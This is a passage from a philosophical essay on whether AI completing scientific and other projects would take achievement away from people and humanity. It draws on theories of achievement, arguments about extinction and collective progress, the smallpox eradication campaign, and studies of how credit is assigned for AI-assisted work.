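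Simon Keller and Douglas Portmore hold that achieving one's goals can itself be a benefit. Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007) gives the example of a man whose company goes bankrupt before it can make him rich, but who then inherits millions from his uncle. He becomes rich through a windfall rather than through his own work. Similarly, if an AI cured a disease without relying on the work of people who had been trying to cure it, the cure would be a windfall for them.

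As Portmore reports, Keller thinks an achievement benefits a person more the more productive effort she put into it, meaning effort that helped bring it about. Keller also thinks the goal need not be rational or worthwhile. Portmore agrees that it matters how much a person has invested in a goal. He imagines three men who want the same thing equally badly. Abe has good reason to think his only chance is to press a button on his TV remote once this evening. Bert has to press one for an hour every day for a year, and Carl has to do the same with a stiffer button. Portmore thinks Carl has the most to gain from success.

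Portmore measures a person's investment by how much they have given up, not by how much effort they have made. He argues that extra effort alone doesn't give someone a reason to choose an option. Someone choosing between the complete works of Hemingway and those of Tolstoy has no reason to pick Hemingway just because his shorter books would mean more trips to the library. To illustrate his own measure, Portmore describes two athletes, Fred and Greg, who train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred loves training and doesn't mind being away from home, while Greg hates both the training and the separation from his family. Greg has more to lose, because if he fails he will have made his sacrifices for nothing. Success would redeem those sacrifices, but it can at most make up for what was given up, so nobody has a reason to make sacrifices just to redeem them later.

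In one of Portmore's cases, Dr Smith neglects her family and gives up professional recognition to work in secret on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one, but has a heart attack on the way to publish it, and a stranger who objects to her use of fetal stem cells destroys the only records. Discovering the cure was a great intellectual feat, but her goal was to cure people, so her sacrifices remain unredeemed.

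Suppose an AI had found the same cure independently a week later. The patients would recover, but her sacrifices would not have contributed to that, so her sacrifices would presumably remain unredeemed. If the AI had learned from her earlier papers, her sacrifices would be at least partly redeemed. On the sacrifice view alone, then, AI would harm only people who had already given something up for a project that it finished without them. Later generations would lose nothing in this way because they would have made no such sacrifices. But Portmore does not treat redemption as the only benefit of achievement. He leaves open that Mozart's symphonies made his life better even if he sacrificed nothing to write them.

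### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can explain why people praise hard work without supposing that achievement is valuable in itself. Perhaps they are praising good character. Or perhaps people learned to admire effort because a community that honours persistence builds more bridges and finds more cures, in which case they would admire it even if it had no value of its own.

*Effort and Achievement* considers whether people who seem to admire achievement are really admiring good character. If people admired persistence only in good causes, such as helping the poor, virtue might be all they were admiring. But they also admire someone who works doggedly towards a personal best in amateur sport, so von Kriegstein concludes that they admire the achievement. There is some evidence against him, since students often think more of a classmate who does well without trying. He answers that these students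 admire ability, not achievement. A sceptic could similarly reply that people who admire success through hard work are admiring determination, which is a good trait even in someone pursuing a personal best.

We can test the sceptic's explanation by keeping character the same and varying only success. Hirji describes a violinist who practises a piece for months and then injures his wrist before the concert. He is as talented and dedicated as if he had performed, but he has achieved less. The audience also missed the music, however, so the sceptic can say that the difference lies in the product. That reply doesn't work for two equally determined climbers on Everest, one of whom is turned back by a storm just below the summit. If the other climber has something more, it is neither better character nor a useful result. Many people would say she does, though a sceptic could still say that she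 merely got what she wanted. Bradford can make little use of this case, since both climbers exercised will and reason almost equally. Dunkle and Portmore can make more of it, because both think the value lies in success.

Sceptics also complain that unnecessary difficulty looks like waste. Bradford considers washing clothes with a washboard, which would be difficult and so an achievement, yet hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to do it. She replies that people bake bread and brew beer in their spare time when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere, and that how people spend their spare time is a good indication of what they value for its own sake. Besides, most people have more valuable achievements to pursue than washing clothes by hand. This is a fair reply, although bakers and brewers also enjoy themselves, which may be why they do it.

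Portmore makes a more useful distinction, between difficulty and tedium. Doing a page of simple sums by hand takes more effort than using a calculator, but no more skill, stamina or ingenuity, and he sees no point in doing it for its own sake. Building a cabin without power tools or climbing Everest without bottled oxygen is more challenging, and can be worth doing for that reason. Together with Hassan's point about racquets, this suggests that difficulty adds value only when the task demands more of a person's abilities. Proving a deep theorem is demanding in this way even if an AI could produce the proof in a minute, but a mathematician could leave ten thousand routine cases along the way to an AI without making the achievement less valuable.

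### One theorem, proved by people or by AI

Suppose a group of mathematicians proves an important theorem after ten hard years. In two other futures, an AI proves it instead, using the same argument, and people understand the proof equally well. In one, the AI proves it before anyone has tried. In the other, the group has already worked on the theorem for nine years and given up a lot for it. The table shows what is missing from each of these futures, assuming the mathematicians do nothing comparable instead.

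| Account | AI proves it before anyone tries | AI proves it after nine years of human work | Where the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Product view | Nothing | Nothing, though the group wasted its labour | Nowhere |
| Bradford | Ten years of will and reason working together | The last year and the success; the nine years keep most of their value | On the world, because these people use their capacities less |
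| Hirji | An activity that tests the limits of the group's theoretical reason | The full expression of that ability, if it takes a discovery | On the world, for the same reason |
| Dunkle | The benefit of doing something that most mathematicians would find unusually hard | The same benefit, since he counts only success | On the mathematicians |
| Keller | The benefit of reaching a goal through effort, which any equally laborious goal could replace | The benefit their nine years of effort would have earned | On the mathematicians |
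| Portmore, on sacrifice alone | Nothing, since nobody has made a sacrifice | The redemption of what they gave up, unless their work helped the AI | On the mathematicians |

Even when the loss is to the world, it comes from particular people achieving less. On Bradford's or Hirji's account, the world would be no worse off if the ten mathematicians in the group had spent those years on something else that used their abilities as fully. None of these accounts describes a loss to humanity beyond the losses of its members.

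## Can humanity as a whole achieve something?

Step 3 of the loss argument is the claim that humanity as a whole can achieve things. Theories of individual achievement don't settle whether that is true. The case for it comes mainly from philosophers who have asked why human extinction would be bad.

### Ideal goods and an unfinished story

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still be to come.

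Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. The second group cares little about the mere sum of happiness and values what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. For this group, extinction would be extremely bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would come in future centuries.

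Parfit doesn't say whether these people care who produces the achievements. He had little reason to ask, since if everyone had died in 1984, science would have stopped. So we can agree with them that great achievements matter without deciding whether they matter as humanity's achievements or just as excellent theories, poems and laws.

In *On maximizing happiness* (1978), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett held that only the welfare of actual people counts, whether they live now or later. He therefore could not oppose extinction on the ground that it would deprive merely possible people of good lives. He still wanted humanity to continue, partly because its story "involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete" (quoted in Knutzen). Bennett treated this as a personal preference and did not expect it to convince anyone else.

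The philosopher Toby Ord treats the question as a moral one. In a 2019 talk about his book *The Precipice*, he pointed out that if each generation had to learn everything anew, people could never have made even a crude iron shovel. He argued that a generation that let humanity die out would "drop the baton" and fail its ancestors. It would betray their trust, not achieve the just world they had worked towards, and not do for its successors what they had done for it. Ord also talks about humanity almost as if it were one person, who could be patient and prudent or not.

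### Projects with a goal

Knutzen doubts that debts to the dead explain why extinction would be bad. He starts instead from the incomplete endeavours that Bennett mentioned and calls his view Unfinished Business.

Knutzen distinguishes projects that have a goal from projects that do not. The goal of science is the systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to it even if they never reach it. He assumes that art has no goal. He repeats the story that Picasso visited the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux and said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." We can ask whether it would be good to go on making art, but not whether it would be good to finish. Knutzen calls the value of keeping something going "perpetuation-value" and the value of completing a worthwhile project, or getting closer to completing it, "progress-value."

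Knutzen contrasts his view with that of the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who explains why extinction would be bad by appealing to what people are attached to. On Knutzen's reading, Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so people want their form of life to continue after them. Suppose that physicists in the year 3200 still taught the physics of 2200 with love and skill, but had discovered nothing new in a thousand years. Scheffler would find little to regret unless the physicists themselves cared about making discoveries, as he accepts many people do. Knutzen would think something important had gone wrong, unless physics was already complete.

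Progress-value depends on the goal being worth reaching. A climber has no reason to finish a climb just because she has started it, and Knutzen says the same of humanity's projects. Progress-value is also limited, because people can complete a theory of nature only once, whereas they can go on adding happiness to the world indefinitely. Knutzen accepts that if people had never taken on such projects, or had finished them all, his view would give no reason to regret extinction. He doesn't think this is a serious problem, because he offers progress-value as one reason among several.

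This limit helps the loss argument. On Bradford's theory, difficult puzzles could replace science, but progress-value sets science apart, because no number of puzzles would bring anyone closer to understanding nature. But the limit helps only if completing the project has less value when a machine does the last part.

Progress-value also covers less than Parfit's list of ideal goods. It excludes the arts because they have no goal. Knutzen counts justice among humanity's goals but denies that it gives people a reason to keep the human story going. Instead, he thinks justice is a reason to make institutions fair if the story continues. He says that feeding everyone may be more important than sending another probe into space, but that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere is the sort of thing that could make continuing worthwhile. Science is therefore the clearest example of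 progress-value.

### The relay race

The idea that the human species can progress, as well as its individual members, is old. Knutzen quotes the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in 1767 that other animals reach all the perfection they can in a single life, while each human generation builds on the foundations laid by earlier ones. Kant similarly thought that human reason would develop fully only in the species.

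Knutzen compares an achievement shared across generations to a relay race, in which only one runner crosses the finishing line but the whole team wins. He then imagines a relay that has a vast number of runners and lasts several lifetimes. The early runners are dead by the time it ends, but they matter as much to the result as the later ones, and they win too. In general, he thinks, people share in a collective achievement by participating in it in an appropriate way, as when one person signs a bill into law but many share the achievement.

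Philosophy Talk's *Intergenerational Obligations and the Rope of Lives* instead compares each generation to a short strand in a long rope, closely intertwined with its neighbours but never touching most of the others. In one way this fits history better than a relay race does, because relay runners know they are in a race, while many of the people who made modern science possible had no idea they were contributing to it. But a rope has no finishing line, so it describes a tradition better than a project with a goal.

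Knutzen doesn't say how large each person's share is. At the Olympics, every member of the winning relay team gets a gold medal, including those who ran only in the heats, but the medal table counts one gold for the country. Suppose an achievement is worth 100 and 200,000 people took part. If each person gets the full value, the total is 20 million, and adding people who do hardly anything would make the achievement better. If they divide it equally, each gets 0.0005, which could hardly matter to anyone's life. It seems more sensible to count the achievement once, as the medal table does, and let people's shares depend on what they did.

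Knutzen would probably not want to rely much on these shares anyway, since he thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's future mainly because of one's own tiny contribution to it. A person who has contributed nothing to science can still hope that others will advance it.

### Meaning without welfare

Knutzen suggests that progress in science matters because of meaning, which he distinguishes from welfare, though he finds it natural and even attractive to think that progress is good only because it makes people's lives better. He imagines that cultural progress stops for good a million years from now. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, so their individual lives may be full of meaning. But the future from then on is less meaningful in another way, since nothing new and interesting will ever happen in the culture.

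Knutzen offers two thought experiments. In the first, scientific progress makes nobody better off, but he still finds it meaningful that future people will discover a unified theory of physical forces. In the second, humanity can either last longer with little cultural achievement or last for a shorter time and reach its full potential. If average welfare and population are the same in both cases, a future of a million years contains twice as much welfare as one of 500,000 years. He thinks it could be rational to choose the more meaningful future even though it contains less total welfare. If so, meaning can't just be welfare. A welfarist will answer that this choice is a mistake, and that people find the shorter future attractive because it makes a better story.

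Knutzen himself raises a related worry. Suppose people all over the world could form a chain of lights that would make a beautiful pattern when seen from space, but nobody would ever see it from there and the people holding the lights would get nothing out of it. Forming the chain would be pointless, and the long pattern of human discoveries might seem pointless in the same way if it doesn't improve anyone's life.

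He replies that insisting on welfare here only restates the view he rejects. He adds that long cultural projects differ from the lights because they aim at something of genuine value, are collective achievements, give meaning to participants' lives, and are things people can identify with and care about. This is a good reply for a project like science, which millions of people follow or work on. It is weaker for a project that nobody cares about any longer, because only the aim and the achievement would be left, and the value of collective achievement is part of what the critic doubts.

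Even if the reply succeeds, Knutzen doesn't say how much weight the value has. He allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it and claims only that it would still count for something. Someone could accept his account and still choose welfare every time the two conflicted.

### Who eradicated smallpox?

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the effort to end it lasted nearly two centuries. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, with cowpox, a mild disease, and found that he was then immune to smallpox. Five years later Jenner predicted that vaccination would eradicate smallpox. In 1803 a Spanish expedition set out to take the vaccine to the Americas. Its doctors kept the vaccine fresh during the voyage by infecting 22 orphan boys two at a time, passing the infection from one pair to the next.

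In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization vote, agreed a year later, but the effort received little money. An intensified campaign began in 1967 under the American doctor Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then endemic in 31 countries, and it made 10 to 15 million people ill that year and killed about 2 million. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. In Nigeria, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so he traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it instead of trying to reach everyone. In India, more than 100,000 health workers searched about 100 million households for cases. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977.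 The Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The intensified campaign had cost about $300 million, and the countries where smallpox was endemic had paid about two thirds of that.

The smallpox eradication campaign easily passes the tests for an achievement. It was difficult for those equipped to try, since campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and malaria all failed. It was also competent, because somebody in the chain knew how to do each job and the organisers changed their methods when cases kept appearing. No single person had all the relevant competence. Jenner knew nothing about viruses, and until 1939 nobody realised that the virus in the vaccine was no longer cowpox. A vaccinator needed to know how to use a forked needle but not how to freeze-dry vaccine.

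The sweating sickness also ended, but without any of this work. It killed thousands of people in England in five epidemics between 1485 and 1551, then disappeared, and nobody knows why. Like smallpox, it no longer threatens anyone, but no one calls its end a victory for humanity. A sceptic can point out that the smallpox campaign also taught people how to fight other diseases, but few people seem to have this in mind when they call it a great achievement.

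It is harder to say whose achievement it was. The table gives some plausible answers.

| Person | What they did | Share in the achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson or Foege | Directed the campaign or worked out its strategy | Large, although neither could have succeeded without the others |
| A health worker in India | Went from door to door looking for cases | Small but real |
| One of the 22 orphans | Carried the vaccine in his body because adults decided that he should | Doubtful, since the expedition needed him but he did not choose to take part |
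| A villager who agreed to vaccination | Closed off one route of infection | Slight |
| A taxpayer in a donor country | Paid a few cents, probably without knowing it | Slight or none |
| Someone born in 1990 | Nothing | None, but benefits as much as anyone |

The people who eradicated smallpox came from dozens of countries, including two superpowers that were pointing nuclear missiles at each other. This very large group came closer to being humanity as a whole than almost any other group in history, but it was still only part of humanity.

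### Bystanders and victims

About 3.5 billion people were alive in 1967, so even if 200,000 of them worked on the smallpox campaign, that was only one person in 17,500. Knutzen would reply that collective achievements also depend on wide social support, such as the work of those who feed and pay the scientists. That support may count for something, but it can't be enough by itself. We don't think farmers have a share in a burglary because they fed the burglar. To take part in a project, people presumably have to do something for the sake of its goal, or at least knowingly support it. Most people did neither for smallpox eradication, and most do neither for particle physics.

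Some people contributed but got little of the credit. In the early eighteenth century Onesimus, an enslaved West African man in Boston, told the minister Cotton Mather how people in his homeland protected themselves by inoculation, the deliberate infection of a healthy person with smallpox matter. Mather promoted the practice in the epidemic of 1721, and historians long credited him and the doctor who carried out the inoculations. This was unjust, but it doesn't count against the idea of collective achievement, because Onesimus had a share in the achievement even when nobody acknowledged it.

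The people a project excluded or harmed pose a more serious difficulty. The historian Paul Greenough has described how smallpox teams in South Asia in the 1970s broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. It would be strange to congratulate those people on their part in the campaign. Knutzen acknowledges that science was long limited to privileged classes from a few cultures, who sometimes pursued it at other people's expense. He uses "humanity's business" to mean only human projects of the right kind. In his view, not everyone has to share a project for it to be bad if it is never completed, and science is open to everyone, at least in aspiration. He thinks that what to do when worthwhile projects conflict is a separate question about justice.

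These replies support his own claim that it would be bad to leave science unfinished, but they do not show that a woman whom every university turned away in 1800 has a share in what the universities discovered. Past exclusion may even make the loss argument more pressing. If AI completed science soon, the people with the most to lose might be those whose countries and families are only now getting the chance to take part.

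### No common will

An orchestra or a company can decide what to do because it has ways of turning its members' opinions into one decision. Political societies can also do this over long periods. Janna Thompson's *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity* (excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's course God and the Good Life) describes how governments make agreements that later generations are supposed to honour, and how citizens see themselves as continuing the struggles of the dead. Humanity as a whole has no government. In matters of health, the nearest thing to one is probably the World Health Assembly, which in 1966 approved the budget for the intensified campaign against smallpox by two votes. The People's Republic of China, with about a fifth of the world's population, was not a member at the time and had already eliminated smallpox by itself.

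People can pursue a goal together without a common will, as long as those who come later knowingly take it over from those who came before. If a common will were necessary, humanity would achieve very little. Zhdanov took over Jenner's goal in his 1958 speech, quoting a letter in which Thomas Jefferson had told Jenner that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. Jenner, Jefferson and Zhdanov never belonged to a single body that could make decisions, but they wanted the same result, and Zhdanov was deliberately finishing what Jenner had started.

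The idea of knowingly taking over a goal fits modern physics and the effort against smallpox after 1796. It fits the invention of farming less well, since none of the people who first planted seeds were trying to bring about civilization. Farming may be the most important thing people have ever done, yet on this account it is unclear whether farming as a whole was an achievement.

### Borrowed pride

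Football supporters say "we won" about matches they didn't play in. Someone born in 1990 who is proud that humanity eradicated smallpox may be doing the same thing. One test of such pride is whether the person would accept blame on the same terms. Thompson's citizens pass, since they try to right their society's historical wrongs as well as honouring its dead. Pride in humanity often fails. People who say "we" eradicated smallpox rarely say that "we" also stockpiled it, yet the Soviet Union, which donated so much of the vaccine, also made the virus into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who later defected, said that it had kept tonnes of the virus for this purpose.

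This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but Knutzen's view doesn't depend on it. A person can be glad that others ended smallpox, or hope that others will find out how common life is in the universe, without claiming credit. Véliz's reaction to AlphaGo's victory may express borrowed pride, or the loss of it, so it is weak evidence that humanity can win anything.

### An agent, or many people taking part

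Ord talks as if humanity were a single agent that grows up, takes risks and may fail its ancestors. Knutzen's account doesn't require this. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is a further being with interests of its own. On his account, humanity making progress in science just means that some future people carry the baton further. It doesn't matter which people do so, and they don't all have to find the work meaningful, though perhaps enough of them must.

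Step 3 is therefore more defensible as the claim that many people, spread over generations, can achieve something together, and that those who take a real part in it have a share in the achievement. Humanity achieves things only in the sense that a country wins a medal. On this version, if AI completed the work, future people would lose shares they would otherwise have had. If Knutzen is right about progress-value, there might also be a loss that belongs to no one in particular, because people would not have finished what people began.

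The size of that second loss depends on how much it matters that *people* carry a project on. A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog imagines that humanity dies out but its culture becomes part of a larger, perhaps galactic, conversation. The writer would prefer humanity to join the conversation itself, but does not think its extinction would then be a catastrophe. If that is the right reaction, most of the value lies in the project continuing, and the loss argument concerns only the remainder, which depends on humans continuing it.

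## Whose achievement is it when AI does the work?

According to step 4 of the loss argument, humanity is not the achiever when AI does the decisive work of a project. But people rely on machines and on one another for almost everything, and they can usually still claim what they do as their own achievement. Whether step 4 is true therefore depends on what kind of help AI is.

### From a telescope to a gift

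In January 1610 Galileo saw points of light near Jupiter, watched them change places over several nights, and concluded that they were moons. The telescope gathered the light, but Galileo chose where to point it and worked out what he was seeing. Nobody gives part of the credit to Hans Lipperhey, the spectacle maker who applied for a patent on the telescope in 1608.

Unlike a telescope, a computer that checks cases carries out part of the reasoning. In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand configurations, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. The theorem is still their achievement, because they worked out which cases to check and why checking them would settle the question.

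A client on Everest does her own climbing but leaves some of the judgement to a hired guide, who picks the route, reads the weather and decides when to turn back. She has still climbed the mountain, though less impressively than if she had led the way.

Someone who commissions an architect can claim even less of the achievement. The government of New South Wales decided it wanted an opera house in Sydney, held a competition, chose among the proposals and paid for the building, but the design is the work of the Danish architect Jørn Utzon.

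Richard Williams, by his own account, planned his daughters' tennis careers before they were born, and he coached them himself. Without him, Serena Williams would probably never have won 23 Grand Slam singles titles. Raising a champion is an achievement of his own, but it is a different achievement from winning those titles.

Finally, if aliens gave humanity a finished theory of physics, people would have contributed nothing to it. The theory would be a windfall, like the lottery winner's prize.

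AI can fall almost anywhere on this scale. The position paper *Credit Where Credit Is Due* distinguishes four levels of AI contribution to science (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer) and matches each to a kind of credit. The borders are hard to draw in practice. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) collected experts' opinions on whether the human counts as the inventor in various cases. When a researcher used AI to test alternatives he already had in mind, one expert compared the AI to any other computer program. Experts disagreed about a researcher who has AI draft the patent claim. One still held the researcher responsible for the invention, while another objected that the researcher had conceived nothing and had only asked for a new claim, as a client asks an architect for a house.

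Even the goal may not be wholly the person's own. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) points out that most methods of tracing contributions track who wrote which part of the final text, so they miss how a person and an AI shape each other's goals. A client whose architect talked her into wanting a very different house has less claim to it than one who knew what she wanted from the start.

Who supplies the judgement matters more than who does most of the work. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes how an AI agent wrote a piece of scientific software under a physicist's supervision. It reports that the agent accounted for most of the working time, but the physicist made all the decisive judgements, including redesigning the program's architecture, rejecting a patch to its calibration and identifying the correct formula. The paper concludes that credit should reflect how irreplaceable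 a contribution was, not how large.

It is right about size, but irreplaceability is a poor test to use instead. By that test, the physicist's credit would shrink if a better agent released next month could have made the same three judgements, even though what the physicist did had not changed. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the theory of natural selection independently, so Darwin was replaceable, but Darwin still discovered it. A better test is who made the judgements on which success depended. In completion by AI, the AI makes them, so humanity is at best in the position of the architect's client.

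### If AI runs the last leg

However, AI would be building on human science. In Knutzen's relay race, runners who died long before the finish still win. If Newton wins when some physicist in 2300 completes the theory of nature, perhaps he also wins when an AI completes it.

Whose achievement it is depends on whether the AI is on the same team as the people who did the earlier work. Suppose the last runner in a relay collapses and a spectator picks up the baton and carries it over the line. The team has not won, however well the others ran, though it might have if the spectator had been its reserve. Nobody signs up for a project that lasts centuries, but people can join one by knowingly taking over its goal. An AI that people had trained on human science and asked to finish it would come much closer to doing this than aliens who finished it after happening to find our textbooks. So if such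 an AI finished the work, Newton would probably still share in the achievement.

When AI finishes work that humans began, the people who would have finished it lose out. *Does meaning require authorship?* (2026), a short blog post, asks whether humans can still be authors of history or only its audience, and observes that many people find meaning in being a cause and not just in enjoying the results. On this view, a living physicist is worse off than Newton, because she has become a spectator just as physics may be about to reach its goals.

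"The last leg" may also misdescribe what AI would do. If people had taken ten steps towards a complete science and AI then took the other 990, people would have covered 1% of the distance. Humanity would have started science, but it would be a stretch to say that humanity had completed it. Step 4 is therefore most defensible as a claim about the part of a project that AI does. Humanity can keep a share in the whole project, and this share is larger the more of the decisive work people had already done.

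### The achievement gap and its critics

Danaher and Nyholm worked out their idea of the achievement gap for paid work. When they judge an achievement they weigh four things together.

- **The value of the output.** A more valuable result makes for a greater achievement. A neutral result, such as winning a game of Go, can still count.
- **The person's causal contribution.** It must be significant and not a matter of luck. They contrast a lottery winner with Bill Gates, who had plenty of luck but also wrote software and ran a company.
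- **The cost of the person's commitment.** This includes time and stress as well as effort. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but she has paid for it with years of training. Costs that people add arbitrarily don't count.
- **Voluntariness.** Coercion can reduce the credit without cancelling the achievement.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation threatens the first three. When machines take over a job entirely, the worker can no longer achieve anything in it. When people and machines share a job, the people often get the less valuable part. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers who maintain machines to a band's road crew, who are necessary for the concert but don't play in it. Automation also requires less commitment from workers, since it is usually meant to save labour, and it weakens the causal link between workers and what the workplace produces.

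People who direct the machines still seem able to claim credit for the results, but there are few such jobs, and machine learning can weaken that claim too. AlphaGo's programmers built the system, but it developed strategies that surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the programmers were not responsible, in any meaningful sense, for its winning moves.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses to the loss of achievement at work. Employers could accept the loss and strengthen other things that make work meaningful, such as skill, independence and good colleagues, though this may not console someone whose job is stapling paper. They could keep part of the work for people, as in a furniture factory where machines build the tables and people carve decorations on them. Workers could think of the result as the achievement of a team that includes the machines. Or people could look for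 achievements outside work, although Danaher and Nyholm warn that automation may cause the same problem there.

Of these ideas, only crediting the team disputes step 4. The others try to replace what people have lost, so they bear on step 5 instead. But the team idea has the problem that the road crew illustrates. Danaher and Nyholm think workers at the margins would have to see their own tasks as somehow essential, and a fully automated science might leave no essential tasks for people.

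The philosopher Daniel Tigard agrees that automation threatens achievement but denies that it creates achievement gaps. By analogy with a responsibility gap, an achievement gap would need a result for which it seems right to praise someone, and nobody suitable to praise. Tigard argues that these never occur together. If a friend you haven't heard from in years sends you birthday wishes, and you then learn that her calendar sent them automatically, you stop thinking that anyone deserves thanks for remembering. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* attributes a similar scepticism about responsibility gaps to Tigard, who thinks that if no human or machine is a fitting target for blame, the demand for one is mistaken.

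Tigard seems to be right about the analogy. Having no one to praise hardly harms a person, but someone with no one to blame may go without an apology or compensation. The loss argument, however, depends only on the claim that no human achieved the result, not on the analogy. Tigard's birthday greeting is a good example of something pleasant that nobody did.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) accepts that automation opens some achievement gaps, but he doubts that it leaves fewer achievements in the world of work as a whole. AI that helps with diagnosis may make a specialist's hard-won skill less important, but it also lets less experienced doctors in remote places cure patients they would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". He also describes "achievement swaps", in which automating one task frees people for another. Statistical software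 spared economists much difficult calculation, and they now spend more time designing models. Cash machines gave bank tellers more time to advise customers.

One worry about spread is that the doctors are no longer doing much. Scripter imagines a woman who can cure any illness by touch, and then a company that gives everyone this power. He concedes that such healers would achieve little, but answers that a real doctor with a diagnostic tool still has to treat, operate and explain. This is a good answer for today's medicine, and he limits it to the near and middle term. If AI did all the decisive work of curing people, doctors would be much more like the company's customers.

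Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their examples, the warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm. Picking a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and shifting that many parcels is as hard as before. The worker has lost control over the work, which Scripter calls an "autonomy gap". The label matters in practice because a manager who thinks the problem is a lack of achievement might introduce prizes for the fastest picker and leave the surveillance in place.

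### Do the builders inherit the credit?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control.

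Good's phrase suggests that if people invented the inventor, perhaps everything it invents is theirs, though he was not making a claim about credit. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a similar case on a small scale from February 2026. Four physicists who had relied heavily on ChatGPT 5.2 wrote a paper that listed Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, as fifth author "on behalf of" the model.

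The scale of cases gives a reason to doubt this. Lipperhey did not discover Jupiter's moons, and Richard Williams did not win his daughter's matches. Creating an achiever, or making the achiever's equipment, is a different accomplishment from what the achiever goes on to do. Karlan likewise thinks that building a complex model is almost certainly an achievement in itself, but not one that gives people a part in the model's discoveries.

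Still, AI developers design their systems in more detail than any parent designs a child. One way to judge how much credit they deserve for a particular result is to ask whether they understand how it came about. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, wrote much of its knowledge of chess by hand, so they could often explain why it preferred one move to another. They have a fair claim to its victory. AlphaGo's programmers have a weaker claim to its individual moves, because they could not have explained most of them.

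The test is too strict if it requires understanding every part of the process. Bradford's driver Rudy gets home competently without knowing how his engine works. Similarly, the developers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had good reason to expect accurate predictions for most proteins. They can claim to have given biologists a vast number of protein structures, which is a great achievement, but they did not work out the shape of any particular protein.

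The difference is larger with general-purpose models. Suppose a company gives its model a thousand open problems, and the model solves 80, including a famous one. If the company had good reason to expect about 80 solutions, it can claim to have brought about that many. But it did not know that the famous problem would be among them or what the solution would be. Similarly, a publisher who signs a thousand novelists can reasonably expect a few masterpieces without being the author of any of them.

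The developers could later study the solution until they understood it completely, which would be an achievement, but they would still not have discovered it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research in information theory, insists on keeping the origin of an argument separate from its verification. If AI supplies a key step in a proof and the researchers check it, the step remains an AI contribution. And if AI systems design their successors, as Good expected, the human developers will be further from the results with each generation, as a champion's grandparents are further from the victory than the parents.

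A more generous version of the claim credits humanity instead of the company, because models learn from what millions of people have written. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that when an AI discovery earns money, software should automatically pay a fee to whoever provided the data, a dividend to the model's developer, and the main reward to the human expert who directed the AI. This might be a fair way to divide the money, but it doesn't settle who made the discovery, since landlords and investors also receive a share of what a laboratory earns without being discoverers. Experiments do give some support to the idea that the source of the training data matters.

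### How people assign credit

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one version of a story about a blogger called Robin, who wrote a post using a standard language model such as ChatGPT, using a model adjusted with Robin's own earlier writing, or without AI. In every version, Robin skimmed the post quickly and published it. When the post was helpful, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit Robin deserved. The table shows how many points Robin lost, on average, by using AI.

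| Country | Standard model | Model adjusted to Robin's writing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| United States | 24.7 | 7.2 |
| China | 11.8 | 6.7 |

The losses with the adjusted model were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Singapore a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing, but Robin got 17.6 points more with the adjusted model than with the standard one. Participants who gave low ratings mentioned a lack of effort or creativity, and those who gave higher ratings pointed out that the model had drawn on Robin's own work.

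One could argue that humanity is to a general language model what Robin is to the adjusted model, because the general model learned from what people wrote. If so, the people who gave Robin credit should also give humanity credit for what AI discovers. But Robin's post was presumably similar to Robin's earlier writing, whereas the discoveries in question go beyond anything in the training data. Also, in China the difference between the two models was only 5.1 points, which could have been chance.

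When the post was full of disinformation, using AI did not significantly reduce the user's blame in any of the three countries with a full comparison, and in the United Kingdom it increased blame by 11 to 13 points. Users can apparently lose credit for good results and still be fully blamed for bad ones.

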